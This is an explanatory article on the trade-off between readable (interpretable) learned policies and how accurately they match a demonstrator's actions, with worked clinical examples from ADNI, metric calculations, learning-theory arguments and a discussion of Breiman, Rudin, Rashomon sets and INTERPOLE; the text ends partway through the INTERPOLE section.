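# The trade-off between transparent policies and action-matching accuracy in learned agents

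## What a readable policy is and how action matching is scored

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each available action, given what the decision-maker has observed so far. A program playing a video game follows a policy, and so does a doctor choosing tests, although the doctor probably couldn't write it down in full. Researchers can estimate a policy from records of what a person or program, called the demonstrator, observed and then did. The estimate is called a learned policy.

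Learned policies differ greatly in how easily a person can understand them. A neural network may store its rule for choosing actions in many thousands of numbers, few of which mean anything on their own. Nobody can follow how an observation leads to an action, so engineers call it a black-box policy. A readable policy is one where a person can trace the steps from observation to action, such as a small decision tree, a short weighted sum or a few lines of code. Research papers often use the term "transparent policy parametrisation" for this kind of policy.

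Action matching is how well a policy predicts the demonstrator's actions on cases not used to fit it. The worry is that a readable policy does this less well than a black-box one. The accuracy gap is the best black-box policy's action-matching score minus the readable policy's score on the same data. Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues (2023) asked in *Explaining by Imitating*, first presented at a conference in 2021, "By learning an interpretable policy, do we sacrifice any accuracy?" Pace, Chan and van der Schaar (2022) wrote in *POETREE* that making a policy understandable "often involves sacrificing action-matching performance". Both groups also proposed readable models of their own, the first based on a doctor's presumed beliefs about the patient's illness and the second on decision trees, so they have a stake in how large the gap appears.

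### One doctor, one decision

Both papers use records from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a study that follows people for years with visits every six months. At each visit, the doctor has a dementia rating for the patient, which the researchers group as normal, questionable impairment or dementia. The doctor then decides whether to order an MRI scan of the brain. A scan is expensive but often informative, because it shows the volume of the hippocampus, which shrinks in Alzheimer's disease.

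Suppose a doctor orders a scan at 20% of visits where the rating is normal, at 80% where it is questionable, and at only 10% once it has reached dementia and a scan would add little. (These figures are invented.) As a decision tree with three end points, or leaves, the policy looks like this:

```
Does the rating show any impairment?
  no  -> order a scan with probability 0.2
  yes -> Has it reached dementia?
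           no  -> order a scan with probability 0.8
           yes -> order a scan with probability 0.1
```

The same policy fits into a weighted sum of two yes-or-no inputs, each worth 1 for yes and 0 for no:

probability of a scan = 0.2 + 0.6 × (any impairment) − 0.7 × (dementia)

A patient with dementia scores 1 on both inputs, which gives 0.2 + 0.6 − 0.7 = 0.1, as in the tree. As code, it takes six lines:

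```
if rating == "normal":
    p_scan = 0.2
elif rating == "questionable":
    p_scan = 0.8
else:
    p_scan = 0.1
```

All three versions give the same probability for every patient. They differ in layout, and clinicians and programmers may prefer different layouts.

In the real data, which come from ADNI, some of the recorded "decisions" may reflect the study's timetable more than a doctor's judgement, so a policy can match them well and still reveal little about how doctors think. ADNI's *Schedules and rollovers* describes a master list that sets which procedures take place at each visit, and *High pulse pressure is a risk factor for prodromal Alzheimer’s disease*, which uses the same data, describes brain imaging at fixed time points.

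### Human records and simulated agents

People build readable policies in two rather different situations, and the situation determines what they can measure.

When the demonstrator is human, the data are usually old records. In medicine, according to Pace and colleagues, the researcher has no reward signal (a number for how good each decision was) and cannot try a policy out, since experimenting on patients would be unethical and impractical. Some clinical datasets do include outcomes. In *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025) use outcomes to choose between treatments, but they fit their model of the doctors only to pairs of patient states and chosen treatments. Action matching is the natural test for that fitting step.

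The other situation starts from a neural network already trained to play a game or control a simulated machine. Fitting a readable policy to the network's actions is called distillation. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) introduced VIPER, an early and much-used method that distills a network into a decision tree. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) distilled trained networks from a public collection into trees, weighted sums and smaller networks. Here the researcher can check which action the network would take in any situation, including ones it never met in training, and can run the copy in the simulator to measure its reward. *MoËT* (2019) distinguishes the copy's reward from its "fidelity", the percentage of times it takes the same action as the network. Fidelity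 is ordinary accuracy with a network as the demonstrator.

A developer can also train a readable policy from the start instead of copying an existing agent. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists 54 works that learn an understandable policy directly and 34 that fit an understandable stand-in to an opaque agent.

The basic method for fitting recorded actions is behaviour cloning, which treats the task as ordinary supervised learning. The steps in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) are short: collect demonstrations, choose a form for the policy, choose a loss function (a measure of how badly the policy predicts), and adjust the policy until the loss is small. A common choice is the logarithmic loss. If *h* is the history, meaning all earlier observations and actions, *z* the present observation and *a* the action the demonstrator took, behaviour cloning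 looks for the policy π that minimises the average of

−log π(*a* | *h*, *z*)

over the recorded decisions. The penalty is small when the policy gave the recorded action a high probability: about 0.22 for a probability of 0.8, against 1.61 for a probability of 0.2. Readability enters at the second step. A search restricted to small trees compares far fewer candidate rules than a search over large neural networks, but the data and the loss can be identical. Clinical papers may call the same exercise propensity estimation or policy recovery, as Matsson, Stempfle and colleagues (2024), in *How Should We Represent History in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?*, point out.

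The formula is limited to situations the demonstrator encountered. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that a policy with low error in those situations may make large errors once it acts on its own, because its choices affect which situations it encounters next.

Medical decisions are also partially observable, because the data don't record the true stage of the disease and the doctor has to infer it from test results accumulated over time. Two patients might both be rated questionable today, although one was normal six months ago and the other has had the same rating for three years with unchanged scans. The three-leaf tree gives both a probability of 0.8, though a doctor might well treat them differently. A policy that used the full history could tell them apart, but the number of possible histories grows quickly. Hüyük and colleagues allow 12 combinations of rating and scan result at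 each visit, which makes 1,728 possible histories after three visits, almost as many as the 1,737 patients in the dataset. The usual black-box comparison is therefore a recurrent network, a neural network that carries a hidden summary of the history from step to step.

Even the full recorded history may omit information that influenced a decision. A doctor may act on a relative's remark or a patient's reluctance, and a policy fitted to the records can't use that information if nobody recorded it. This is often less of a problem with simulated agents, since in many standard tasks the policy receives all the relevant information about the current situation.

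### Ten decisions scored by hand

Suppose we test the three-leaf policy on ten visits that were not used to fit it. The last column is the squared difference between the policy's probability of a scan and what happened, counting a scan as 1 and no scan as 0.

| Visit | Rating | Policy's probability of a scan | Scan ordered? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | 0.2 | No | 0.04 |
| 2 | Normal | 0.2 | No | 0.04 |
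| 3 | Normal | 0.2 | No | 0.04 |
| 4 | Normal | 0.2 | Yes | 0.64 |
| 5 | Questionable | 0.8 | Yes | 0.04 |
| 6 | Questionable | 0.8 | Yes | 0.04 |
| 7 | Questionable | 0.8 | Yes | 0.04 |
| 8 | Questionable | 0.8 | No | 0.64 |
| 9 | Dementia | 0.1 | No | 0.01 |
| 10 | Dementia | 0.1 | No | 0.01 |

*Accuracy* is the share of actions the policy predicts correctly when each probability is converted into a single prediction. Here, a probability above 0.5 counts as a prediction that the doctor orders a scan. The policy is then wrong at visits 4 and 8 and right at the other eight, so its accuracy is 0.8. As a baseline, a policy that never predicts a scan would score 0.6, because the doctor ordered none at six of the ten visits. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians, warns that accuracy misleads when one outcome dominates. If doctors ordered scans at one visit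 in twenty, a policy that never predicted one would be 95% accurate but would miss every scan.

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only ranking and doesn't use the 0.5 cut-off. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the proportion of pairs, one case with the event and one without, in which the case with the event has the higher probability. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Four visits with a scan and six without make 24 pairs, and a tie counts as half. Visits 5, 6 and 7 each rank above five of the visits without a scan and tie with visit 8, so each scores 5.5 points. Visit 4 ties with visits 1, 2 and 3, ranks below visit 8, and ranks above visits 9 and 10, so it scores 3.5. The total is 20 points out of 24, which gives an AUROC of 0.83.

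The *Brier score* is the average of the ten squared errors in the last column, here 1.54 / 10 = 0.154, and lower is better. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) gives two reference points. Always predicting 0.5 gives a score of 0.25 regardless of the outcomes, while always predicting the action's overall rate gives that rate minus its square, here 0.4 − 0.16 = 0.24.

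These measures can disagree, because a policy may choose the right actions while giving poor probabilities. Calibration is the match between probabilities and observed frequencies. At visits where a well-calibrated policy gives a scan a probability of 0.8, the doctor orders one about 80% of the time. If the three leaves change from 0.2, 0.8 and 0.1 to 0.02, 0.98 and 0.01, every prediction stays on the same side of 0.5 and the ranking stays the same, so accuracy and AUROC do not change. But the policy now gives a scan a probability of 0.98 at all four "questionable" visits, although the doctor ordered a scan at only three. Van Calster and colleagues give a more extreme example, dividing every probability by 100.

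| Probabilities for normal, questionable, dementia | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.154 |
| 0.02, 0.98, 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.192 |
| 0.002, 0.008, 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.395 |

The policy in the bottom row ranks patients as well as the original, but its probabilities are worse than predicting 0.5 every time. That might not matter to someone who wants only a ranking, but it should matter a good deal to anyone who uses the probabilities themselves, for instance to estimate from old records how a new treatment policy would have done.

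The Brier score detects both alterations, but it reflects the ability to tell cases apart as well as calibration. Hoessly lists the belief that a low score proves good calibration as a common misconception. Hüyük and colleagues and Pace and colleagues both label their Brier results "calibration", although those results reflect both properties.

A Brier score of zero is also unrealistic. If the doctor orders scans with probabilities of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.1, a policy with those same probabilities still has an expected score of 0.146 on these ten visits, because individual decisions vary. No black box that uses only the rating could be expected to score lower. Policies generally get low scores when the action is rare, so comparing two policies is meaningful only on the same cases. Hoessly shows that a probability wrong by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the expected score, so a difference in the second decimal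 place can reflect fairly large errors in individual probabilities.

Pace and colleagues also report AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. It is high when most of the scans a policy predicts took place and the policy misses few of the scans that did. Unlike AUROC, it depends on how common the action is, so 0.8 on one measure is not comparable with 0.8 on the other.

### Following one decision or grasping the whole policy

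These scores don't measure whether a policy is readable. "Readable" also has two meanings that are easy to confuse, since it can mean that a person can work out a single answer by hand or that the whole model is small. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, started from the idea that a person should be able to take the inputs and work through every calculation in reasonable time. He called this simulatability, a term still used in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026). He then noticed that for some models, the size of the whole model is a poor guide to the effort of working out one answer.

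A balanced decision tree with 1,024 leaves needs only ten questions to reach an action, so a patient person could work one out with a pencil. But nobody could hold all 1,024 leaves in mind and say what the policy does in general. With a weighted sum of 200 inputs, working out even one action takes all 200 terms. Lipton concluded that neither trees nor weighted sums are inherently readable, and that a compact neural network could be more transparent than a very deep tree.

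Kohler and colleagues measure this distinction by using the time a computer takes to choose one action as a stand-in for the effort of following a single decision, and the policy's size in bytes as a stand-in for the effort of reading all of it. Before measuring, they write every policy out in full as plain code, because a command such as `policy.predict(s)` can run any policy without showing how it works. In Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a car must climb out of a valley, one of their written-out policies consists of three weighted sums of the car's position and speed, with nine numbers in all. The car takes the action with the largest total.

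Whether a person needs to understand the whole policy or only individual predictions depends on what the policy is for. Matsson and colleagues (2024) argue that a policy meant to explain how doctors decide should ideally be understandable in its entirety, whereas in a clinic it may be enough to understand the prediction for the current patient, so that the doctor can catch an error. One of their trees, for rheumatoid arthritis treatment, needed around 30 leaves to fit well. They thought it might be too large for a person to understand as a whole, but each path through it was short enough to help explain a particular decision.

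## Why a readable form can lose accuracy, and when it need not

Anyone who insists on a readable policy chooses from a smaller set of candidates. If a large set of policies includes all the readable ones, its best policy must be at least as accurate as the best readable policy, since the readable policy is one of its members. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, write this as an inequality:

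R_best(all policies) ≤ R_best(readable policies)

Here R is the risk, the probability of a wrong prediction on a new case, and R_best is the lowest risk that any policy in the set achieves. The inequality holds under any definition of a readable policy that is fixed before training.

But the inequality compares the best policy in each set, while researchers only have the policies their training methods found from a limited number of records. Among those, a readable policy can be more accurate. The inequality also requires the large set to contain the small one. A given neural network can't reproduce every decision tree exactly, although a large enough network can usually come close.

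### Where the gap comes from

Dziugaite and colleagues split the risk of a learned policy into two parts:

R(learned policy) = R_best + [R(learned policy) − R_best]

R_best is the *approximation error*, the risk that remains even with the best policy in the set. It includes any randomness in the demonstrator's choices, which no policy can predict. The part in brackets is the *estimation error*, the extra risk that comes from learning from a finite sample.

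Moving to a readable form can't reduce the approximation error, but it often reduces the estimation error, because a small set of policies has fewer ways to fit noise in the data. Suppose, with invented figures, that the best black-box policy has a risk of 10% and the best readable one 13%. With few records, estimation error adds 6 points to the black box's risk and 2 to the readable policy's, so the readable policy has the lower risk, at 15% against 16%. With many more records, it adds only 1 point and 0.3 points, and the black box has the lower risk, at 11% against 13.3%.

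Learning theory puts a limit on the estimation error. If the training method finds the policy with the fewest errors on *m* records, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimation error is no more than a constant times

√((V + log(1/δ)) / *m*)

where V, the VC dimension, is the largest number of cases that policies in the set can label in every possible way. For a weighted sum of two inputs with a cut-off, V is 3. Large trees and networks have much higher values and need more records for the same guarantee. Since four times as many records halve the limit, the small model's advantage fades as data accumulate. Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that almost any relationship between accuracy and readability is possible.

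For someone building a policy, it helps to divide the gap further, because the remedies differ.

| Source | What happens | Do more records help? |
|---|---|---|
| Form | No policy of the chosen form expresses the demonstrator's rule | No |
| History | The policy lacks earlier observations that affected the decision | No |
| Training | A better readable policy exists, but the algorithm misses it | Not reliably |
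| Simplification | Engineers convert a trained model into a simpler one, which changes some predictions | Not reliably |
| Small-sample advantage (narrows the gap) | The readable policy overfits less than the black box | No, they reduce the advantage |

Pace and colleagues simulated doctors who treat any patient who tested positive at the current visit or either of the previous two. On these data, the belief-based model of Hüyük and colleagues reached an AUROC of only 0.84, against 0.98 for a recurrent network and 0.99 for Pace and colleagues' own tree, which carries a summary of the history. Pace and colleagues attribute the belief-based model's lower score to its restrictions on how a patient's state can change.

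A readable policy may lose accuracy if it ignores history. On data about antibiotic prescriptions in intensive care, an ordinary tree without patient history scored 0.50, no better than guessing. A recurrent network scored 0.67, and a tree with a memory scored 0.68. The two trees also learn differently, so the missing history may not explain the whole gap between their scores.

Requiring a readable form can make a rule harder to learn. Dziugaite and colleagues describe an extreme case, using rules of the form "treat if everything on list A is true, or everything on list B, or everything on list C". No efficient algorithm can learn all such rules and return them in that form unless two classes of problem, RP and NP, are equal, which few computer scientists expect. But an algorithm can efficiently learn the same rules in a longer, less readable form that makes identical decisions. The longer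 form takes every combination of one condition from each list and requires at least one of the three to be true, so three lists of five conditions become 125 requirements.

Pace and colleagues train a tree that weighs many variables at each node, then simplify it for readers by keeping only the variable with the largest weight at each node. Any accuracy lost in this step is a conversion loss, and its size depends heavily on the training method.

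An accuracy gap alone doesn't show which source is responsible, but comparing a readable policy's errors on the training records with its errors on new ones can help narrow down the cause. If the policy does about equally badly on both, it isn't overfitting, and the likely causes are its form, its inputs or its training. If it does much better on the training records, a smaller policy or more data may help.

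### Two rules that suit different forms

Suppose a doctor looks at two test results, x1 and x2, each scaled from 0 to 1, and treats the patient whenever x1 + x2 is more than 1. The results are spread evenly over the square of possible values. On a plot, the boundary between treating and not treating is the diagonal from the top left corner to the bottom right.

An axis-aligned tree tests one variable against one threshold at each node, so it can draw only horizontal and vertical boundaries. One such tree cuts the square into *m* columns of equal width and sets a single threshold for x2 in each, at the height where the diagonal crosses the middle of the column. The tree is wrong in two triangles per column, one on either side of the middle. Each triangle has two short sides of length 1/(2*m*), so its area is 1/(8*m*²). The tree has 2*m* leaves, and its total error over all the columns is 1/(4*m*).

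| Columns | Leaves | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 25% |
| 4 | 8 | 6.25% |
| 25 | 50 | 1% |

No other arrangement of the same number of leaves would have a lower error than the column tree. Every leaf is a rectangle with one predicted action. If the diagonal crosses a leaf over a horizontal distance *s*, the leaf contains a triangle of area *s*²/2 on each side of the line, and its action must be wrong on at least one of them. The distances add up to 1, so with L leaves the total error is smallest when each distance is 1/L. This gives a minimum of 1/(2L), which is the column tree's error.

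The weighted-sum rule "treat if x1 + x2 − 1 is above zero" matches the doctor's rule exactly, and most people would find it easier to read than a tree with 50 leaves. The tree also needs more data, since 200 records would leave only about four for each leaf.

Suppose a doctor treats when exactly one of two signs is high. A tree with four leaves, one for each combination of signs, matches this rule perfectly, but no single weighted sum can. Such a sum starts with a constant *b*, adds *w*1 if the first sign is high and *w*2 if the second is high, and leads to treatment when the total is above zero. Treating patients with one high sign requires both *w*1 + *b* and *w*2 + *b* to be above zero, so *w*1 + *w*2 + 2*b* must be above zero. Leaving the other patients untreated requires both *b* and *w*1 + *w*2 + *b* to be zero or less, so *w*1 + *w*2 + 2*b* must also be zero or less, which is a contradiction.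 If the four combinations are equally common, the best weighted sum gets three of them right and has an error of 25%.

Adding the right input fixes both failures. A tree needs only two leaves for the diagonal rule if x1 + x2 is a variable, and a weighted sum matches the other rule if a variable records whether exactly one sign is high. How much accuracy a readable form loses therefore depends on how people prepare the data as well as on the form.

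### Breiman's table and Rudin's reply

The statistician Leo Breiman helped develop both CART, a standard method for building decision trees, and the random forest, in which many trees vote. Breiman (2001) gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and gave forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He wrote, "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods." As evidence, he compared the two on ten data sets, and the forest had the lower error on every one.

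| Data set | Single tree's error | Forest's error |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| Glass types | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Letters | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |

The difference ranges from about 1 point for diabetes to almost 11 for handwritten digits. In the digit data, each input is the brightness of one of 256 pixels, and comparing a single pixel to a threshold does very little to identify the digit.

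The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued against a general trade-off for years. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, points out that Breiman treated CART as if it were the best possible tree. CART chooses splits by rules of thumb and never optimises the tree as a whole. The two-sign rule shows how badly this can go. If the four combinations are equally common, the doctor treats half the patients whichever sign CART looks at first, so neither split seems useful, although a perfect tree is only one step further on. Newer methods can find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes, according to Rudin. Breiman's table therefore combines the loss from the form with the loss from the training method, and nobody can separate them using the table alone. (For the diagonal rule, a better search would gain nothing, because the limit of 1/(2L) applies to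 every axis-aligned tree.)

Rudin also counts more models as simple. A linear model's score has to rise or fall steadily with age, which is rarely right in medicine or criminal justice. A generalised additive model, which adds up one curve for each variable, can show risk falling with age and then levelling off, and it still fits on a sheet of paper.

Most of the practical evidence comes from tabular data with meaningful variables. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that interpretability must reduce accuracy. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set, whereas understanding the model let the team find errors in the data and improve the predictions significantly. A three-rule model using only age and past crimes predicted re-arrest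 as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that needs more than 130 factors. Rudin accepts that deep learning brings major gains in computer vision, but she thinks some kinds of interpretability are possible there without losing accuracy.

These are predictions of events, such as a fire or an arrest, and a doctor's choices may follow different patterns. Rudin is also an author of the main theoretical papers arguing that readability need not reduce accuracy, discussed below, so those papers are not independent evidence. Still, her examples refute the claim that readability always reduces accuracy. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) states that the trade-off arises when no accurate model is interpretable. Whether an accurate, interpretable model exists has to be checked for each problem.

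### Two citations for a cost

Pace and colleagues cite two works when they write that understandable policies often match actions less well. Neither work measures such a loss.

Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, trained hundreds of models on each data set, kept those above a chosen accuracy threshold, and then looked for the ones whose predictions people could work out fastest. They report no accuracy on held-out test data. For a set of census records, their best trees reached 0.83 on validation data and they set the threshold at 0.8, so they allowed a loss of about 3 points but didn't measure one. The closest they come to describing a loss of accuracy is a remark that logistic regression reached 0.71 on forest cover data, and that they set the threshold for neural networks at 0.75 to justify using them. Their procedure relies on there being many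 accurate models, some easier to follow than others.

In *Inverse Online Learning* (Chan, Curth and van der Schaar, 2022), the readable model was more accurate. It models each decision to accept or refuse a donated liver using a weighted sum, with weights that change as the transplant centre gains experience.

| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum with changing weights | 0.824 |
| Deep network, behaviour cloning | 0.803 |
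| Fixed weighted sum, behaviour cloning | 0.798 |

This result isn't clean evidence that a policy can be made readable without losing accuracy. A neural network sets the changing weights from a memory of earlier offers, decisions and outcomes, so a person can follow a single decision but not how the weights were chosen. Chan and colleagues attribute the model's lead to its ability to change over time, which the two cloned policies lack. Comparing those two policies is more informative about the effect of form, and the deep network gained only 0.005 over the other.

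### Why noise helps small models

Breiman also noticed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. There are about 140,000 ways to choose 5 variables out of 30 for a regression, and many may come within 1% of the best. Rudin argues that this observation undermines Breiman's other one, because if there are many good models, some are likely to be simple.

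In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) try to explain why so many good models exist. They define the Rashomon set as all models whose error on the data is within a small margin θ of the lowest, and the Rashomon ratio as the share of all models under consideration that are in that set. They use "noise" to mean randomness in the label, which here is the demonstrator's action.

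Their argument has four steps. Noise in the labels makes a model's measured errors more variable. This makes results on the training data a poorer guide to new data. Analysts see the gap when they test on held-out records, and restrict themselves to simpler models in response. A larger share of these simpler models is close to the best among them, so analysts have a better chance of finding one that is simpler still.

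They tested the steps separately. When they added noise to four real data sets, the tree depth that did best in cross-validation fell. In 19 data sets, the Rashomon ratio fell as they allowed deeper trees or more variables. When they flipped up to 25% of labels at random, the number of near-best trees of a fixed depth rose on average across 12 data sets.

Noise also narrows the gap more directly. If the doctor departs from the diagonal rule at random in 20% of cases, a policy that matches the rule exactly is wrong 20% of the time. The eight-leaf tree differs from the rule for 6.25% of patients, and for those it is wrong 80% of the time instead of 20%. Its total error is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.0625, or 23.75%. The gap is therefore 3.75 points, down from 6.25 without noise. If the doctor departed from the rule 40% of the time, the gap would be 1.25 points.

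However, the tree is exactly as far from the doctor's rule as before. A small accuracy gap between the readable policy and the black box on noisy data doesn't show that the readable policy matches the rule, which matters if the purpose is to learn how doctors decide.

Semenova and colleagues say that most of the evidence linking noise to the number of good models is experimental, and that they lack a tight set of theoretical bounds. Their classification results count errors as right or wrong, and they don't yet know how to extend these results to some other ways of scoring a classifier. This limits the results' use for behaviour cloning, which usually minimises the logarithmic loss, and for anyone who needs good probabilities. In their bound, the difference between training and test error grows with the variability of the errors but shrinks with the number of records, so an analyst with plenty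 of noisy data has less reason to choose a simpler model.

### What the maze theorem proves

The noise argument has little to offer for an agent that always takes the same action in the same situation. For such agents there is a different argument, from planning. Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, prove that a maze with *k* obstacles in *d* dimensions always has an optimal policy in the form of a decision tree of depth

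O(log *k* + 2^*d*)

The notation means that, for large mazes, the depth grows no faster than a constant times the expression in brackets. In two or three dimensions, the depth grows only logarithmically with the number of obstacles.

In two dimensions, the proof by Mansour and colleagues extends the sides of every obstacle into lines across the whole plane and adds two more lines through the goal. The lines divide the plane into rectangles, and an agent in an obstacle-free rectangle can reach any of its corners without hitting an obstacle. Mansour and colleagues show that some shortest route always runs from corner to corner, so a standard algorithm can compute the distance from each corner to the goal. The tree first finds the agent's rectangle by repeatedly halving the list of lines. For each corner of that rectangle, it then adds the agent's distance from the corner to the corner's distance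 from the goal, and it picks the corner with the smallest total.

With 100 obstacles there are up to 201 lines in each direction. Finding the rectangle takes about eight tests for each coordinate, and choosing among four corners takes three more, so a person could follow one decision in about 19 tests. But the lines create around 40,000 rectangles, and the tree needs at least one leaf for each free rectangle. The theorem limits the tree's depth but puts no comparable limit on its size. Kohler and colleagues ask how Mansour and colleagues can be sure that such trees are interpretable, and the objection seems right for the policy as a whole.

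The theorem also has demanding assumptions. The obstacles are boxes aligned with the axes, and whoever builds the tree knows their locations. The agent knows its exact position. Its moves either always succeed or fail with a fixed probability, and a failed move leaves it in place. Each node may test a weighted sum of the coordinates, which an axis-aligned tree cannot do. In ten dimensions, the term 2^*d* is 1,024. Mansour and colleagues say that nobody has found interpretable policies for Go, chess or Atari games that match the known black-box ones, and that how much performance interpretability would sacrifice there is unknown.

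Even when all its assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees only that *some* optimal policy is a shallow tree, and a particular agent may follow a different optimal policy. The tree can then earn the same reward as the agent without matching its actions. For example, if the goal is three squares to the right and three up, with nothing in the way, there are 20 equally short routes. A tree that goes right and then up earns the same reward as an agent that zigzags, but it often predicts the agent's next move incorrectly. Mansour and colleagues illustrate this with two optimal policies for the same maze, whose trees have different depths.

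### Doctors' records and neural agents

The accuracy gap is probably small when policies are learned from records of human decisions. Clinical data sets often hold only a few thousand patients, which gives small models a statistical advantage, and doctors vary in ways that no model can predict. But whether variation is noise depends on what the policy can observe. Choices that reflect patients' histories look random to a policy that uses only today's rating, but a recurrent network may be able to predict them. Noise is therefore a better reason to use a simple form than to use a short history.

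Medical data sets aren't necessarily noisy. In Breiman's breast cancer data, a single tree was right 94% of the time, and a random forest made half as many errors.

A neural agent that always takes its highest-scoring action is close to the opposite case. Its actions show no randomness to a policy that has all the same inputs, and researchers can collect as many actions as they like. Both the readable policy and the black-box copy can then have very little estimation error, and the remaining gap comes from the form, the training and any simplification. Rudin makes a similar distinction between noisy and deterministic problems, and accepts that the Rashomon effect may be weaker without noise.

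A black box's estimation error can also have a lower limit when the model fits the agent almost perfectly. Dziugaite and colleagues note that this limit usually shrinks in proportion to √(C/*m*), where C is the capacity of the set of policies (a measure of its flexibility, such as the VC dimension) and *m* is the number of records. If the best policy in the set has almost no error, the limit can shrink in proportion to C/*m*. For example, with 10,000 records and ignoring constants, the limit is about 0.03 for a readable set with a capacity of 10 that can't express the agent's rule, and 0.01 for a black-box set with a capacity of 100 that can. The black box then has the advantage on estimation as well as approximation.

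The diagonal rule is a fair model of this situation. Whether the loss is serious depends on how well the agent's rule suits the chosen form. Kohler and colleagues found that their distilled policies almost always earned as much reward as the original network on simple control tasks, but on average fell well short of it on simulated robots and Atari games. Some of those policies were small neural networks, so the readable form can't fully explain the shortfall. Developers who train a readable policy directly have more freedom because they can accept any policy that earns enough reward, even if it rarely takes the same actions as the network.

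## Choosing the form of the policy

The form of a policy determines which of its steps a person can follow and which rules it can express. The simplest forms turn one row of inputs into an action, so if a patient's earlier visits matter, someone has to summarise them as extra inputs. Several designs published between 2019 and 2024 build the patient's history into the model, and each makes a different part of the decision readable.

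### Trees, weighted sums and risk scores

Axis-aligned trees suit rules made of cut-offs and exceptions, and Pace and colleagues note that many clinical guidelines already have this form. *SPOT* (2025) notes that such trees can represent non-linear behaviour, for example a treatment that starts above one value and stops above another. They do worse on gradual trade-offs such as the diagonal rule, which they can approximate only in steps. Tree methods have also tended to need hand-made features or structured inputs, according to *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025).

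Weighted sums usually appear as logistic regression, which turns a score into a probability:

score = *b* + *w*1*x*1 + *w*2*x*2 + …

probability = σ(score) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88 and a score of −2 gives 0.12. With more than two actions, the policy computes one score per action, raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which is called softmax. This form suits decisions in which separate pieces of evidence add up, but it fails on cases like the two-sign rule unless someone supplies a combined input.

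A risk score is a weighted sum with small whole numbers as weights. A doctor might add 3 points for a questionable dementia rating and 1 point for being over 75, then look up the total in a short table of probabilities. The doctor can do this without a computer, but whole-number weights leave fewer rules to choose from. Matsson and colleagues used risk scores only for the ADNI scans, where the decision is yes or no, because their version can't handle more than two actions.

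### INTERPOLE: acting on a belief about the illness

Hüyük and colleagues model a doctor who never sees the true stage of a disease but holds a belief, which is a probability for each stage. In their model, INTERPOLE, the doctor updates this belief after every observation and chooses the next action based only on the belief. For the ADNI data, the stages are normal functioning, mild cognitive impairment and dementia.

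The update is

*b*_new(*s*′) ∝ Σ_*s* *b*(*s*) × *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × *O*(*z* | *a*, *s*′)

Here *b*(*s*) is the current belief that the patient is in stage *s*, *a* is the action the doctor has just taken, and *z* is the observation that follows. *T* is the doctor's estimate of the chance that the patient moves from stage *s* to stage *s*′, and *O* is the chance of observing *z* in stage *s*′. The sign ∝ means that the results still need to be divided by their total to add up to 1.

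Suppose a doctor orders a scan and it shows a small hippocampus. The doctor thinks that a normal patient has a 20% chance of becoming mildly impaired between visits, and that a mildly impaired patient has a 25% chance of developing dementia. (All the figures are invented, and the example leaves out the dementia rating.)

| | Normal | Mild impairment | Dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief before the scan | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
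| After allowing for progression | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Chance of a small hippocampus | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Product of the two rows above | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| New belief (divided by the total, 0.40) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

To choose an action, INTERPOLE gives each action a mean vector, which is roughly the belief at which the doctor is most inclined to take it. The nearer the current belief is to an action's mean vector μ_*a*, the more probable the action:

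π(*a* | *b*) = exp(−η‖*b* − μ_*a*‖²) / Σ_*a*′ exp(−η‖*b* − μ_*a*′‖²)

The double bars stand for straight-line distance. η sets how consistent the doctor is. When η is zero, every action is equally likely, and when it is very high, the doctor always takes the nearest one.

Suppose η is 5 and the mean vectors are (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) for another scan and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) for no scan. The squared distance from the new belief (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) is 0 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 for another scan and 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.42 for no scan. The two exponentials are e^(−0.4) = 0.67 and e^(−2.1) = 0.12, so the probability of another scan is 0.67 / (0.67 + 0.12) = 0.85.

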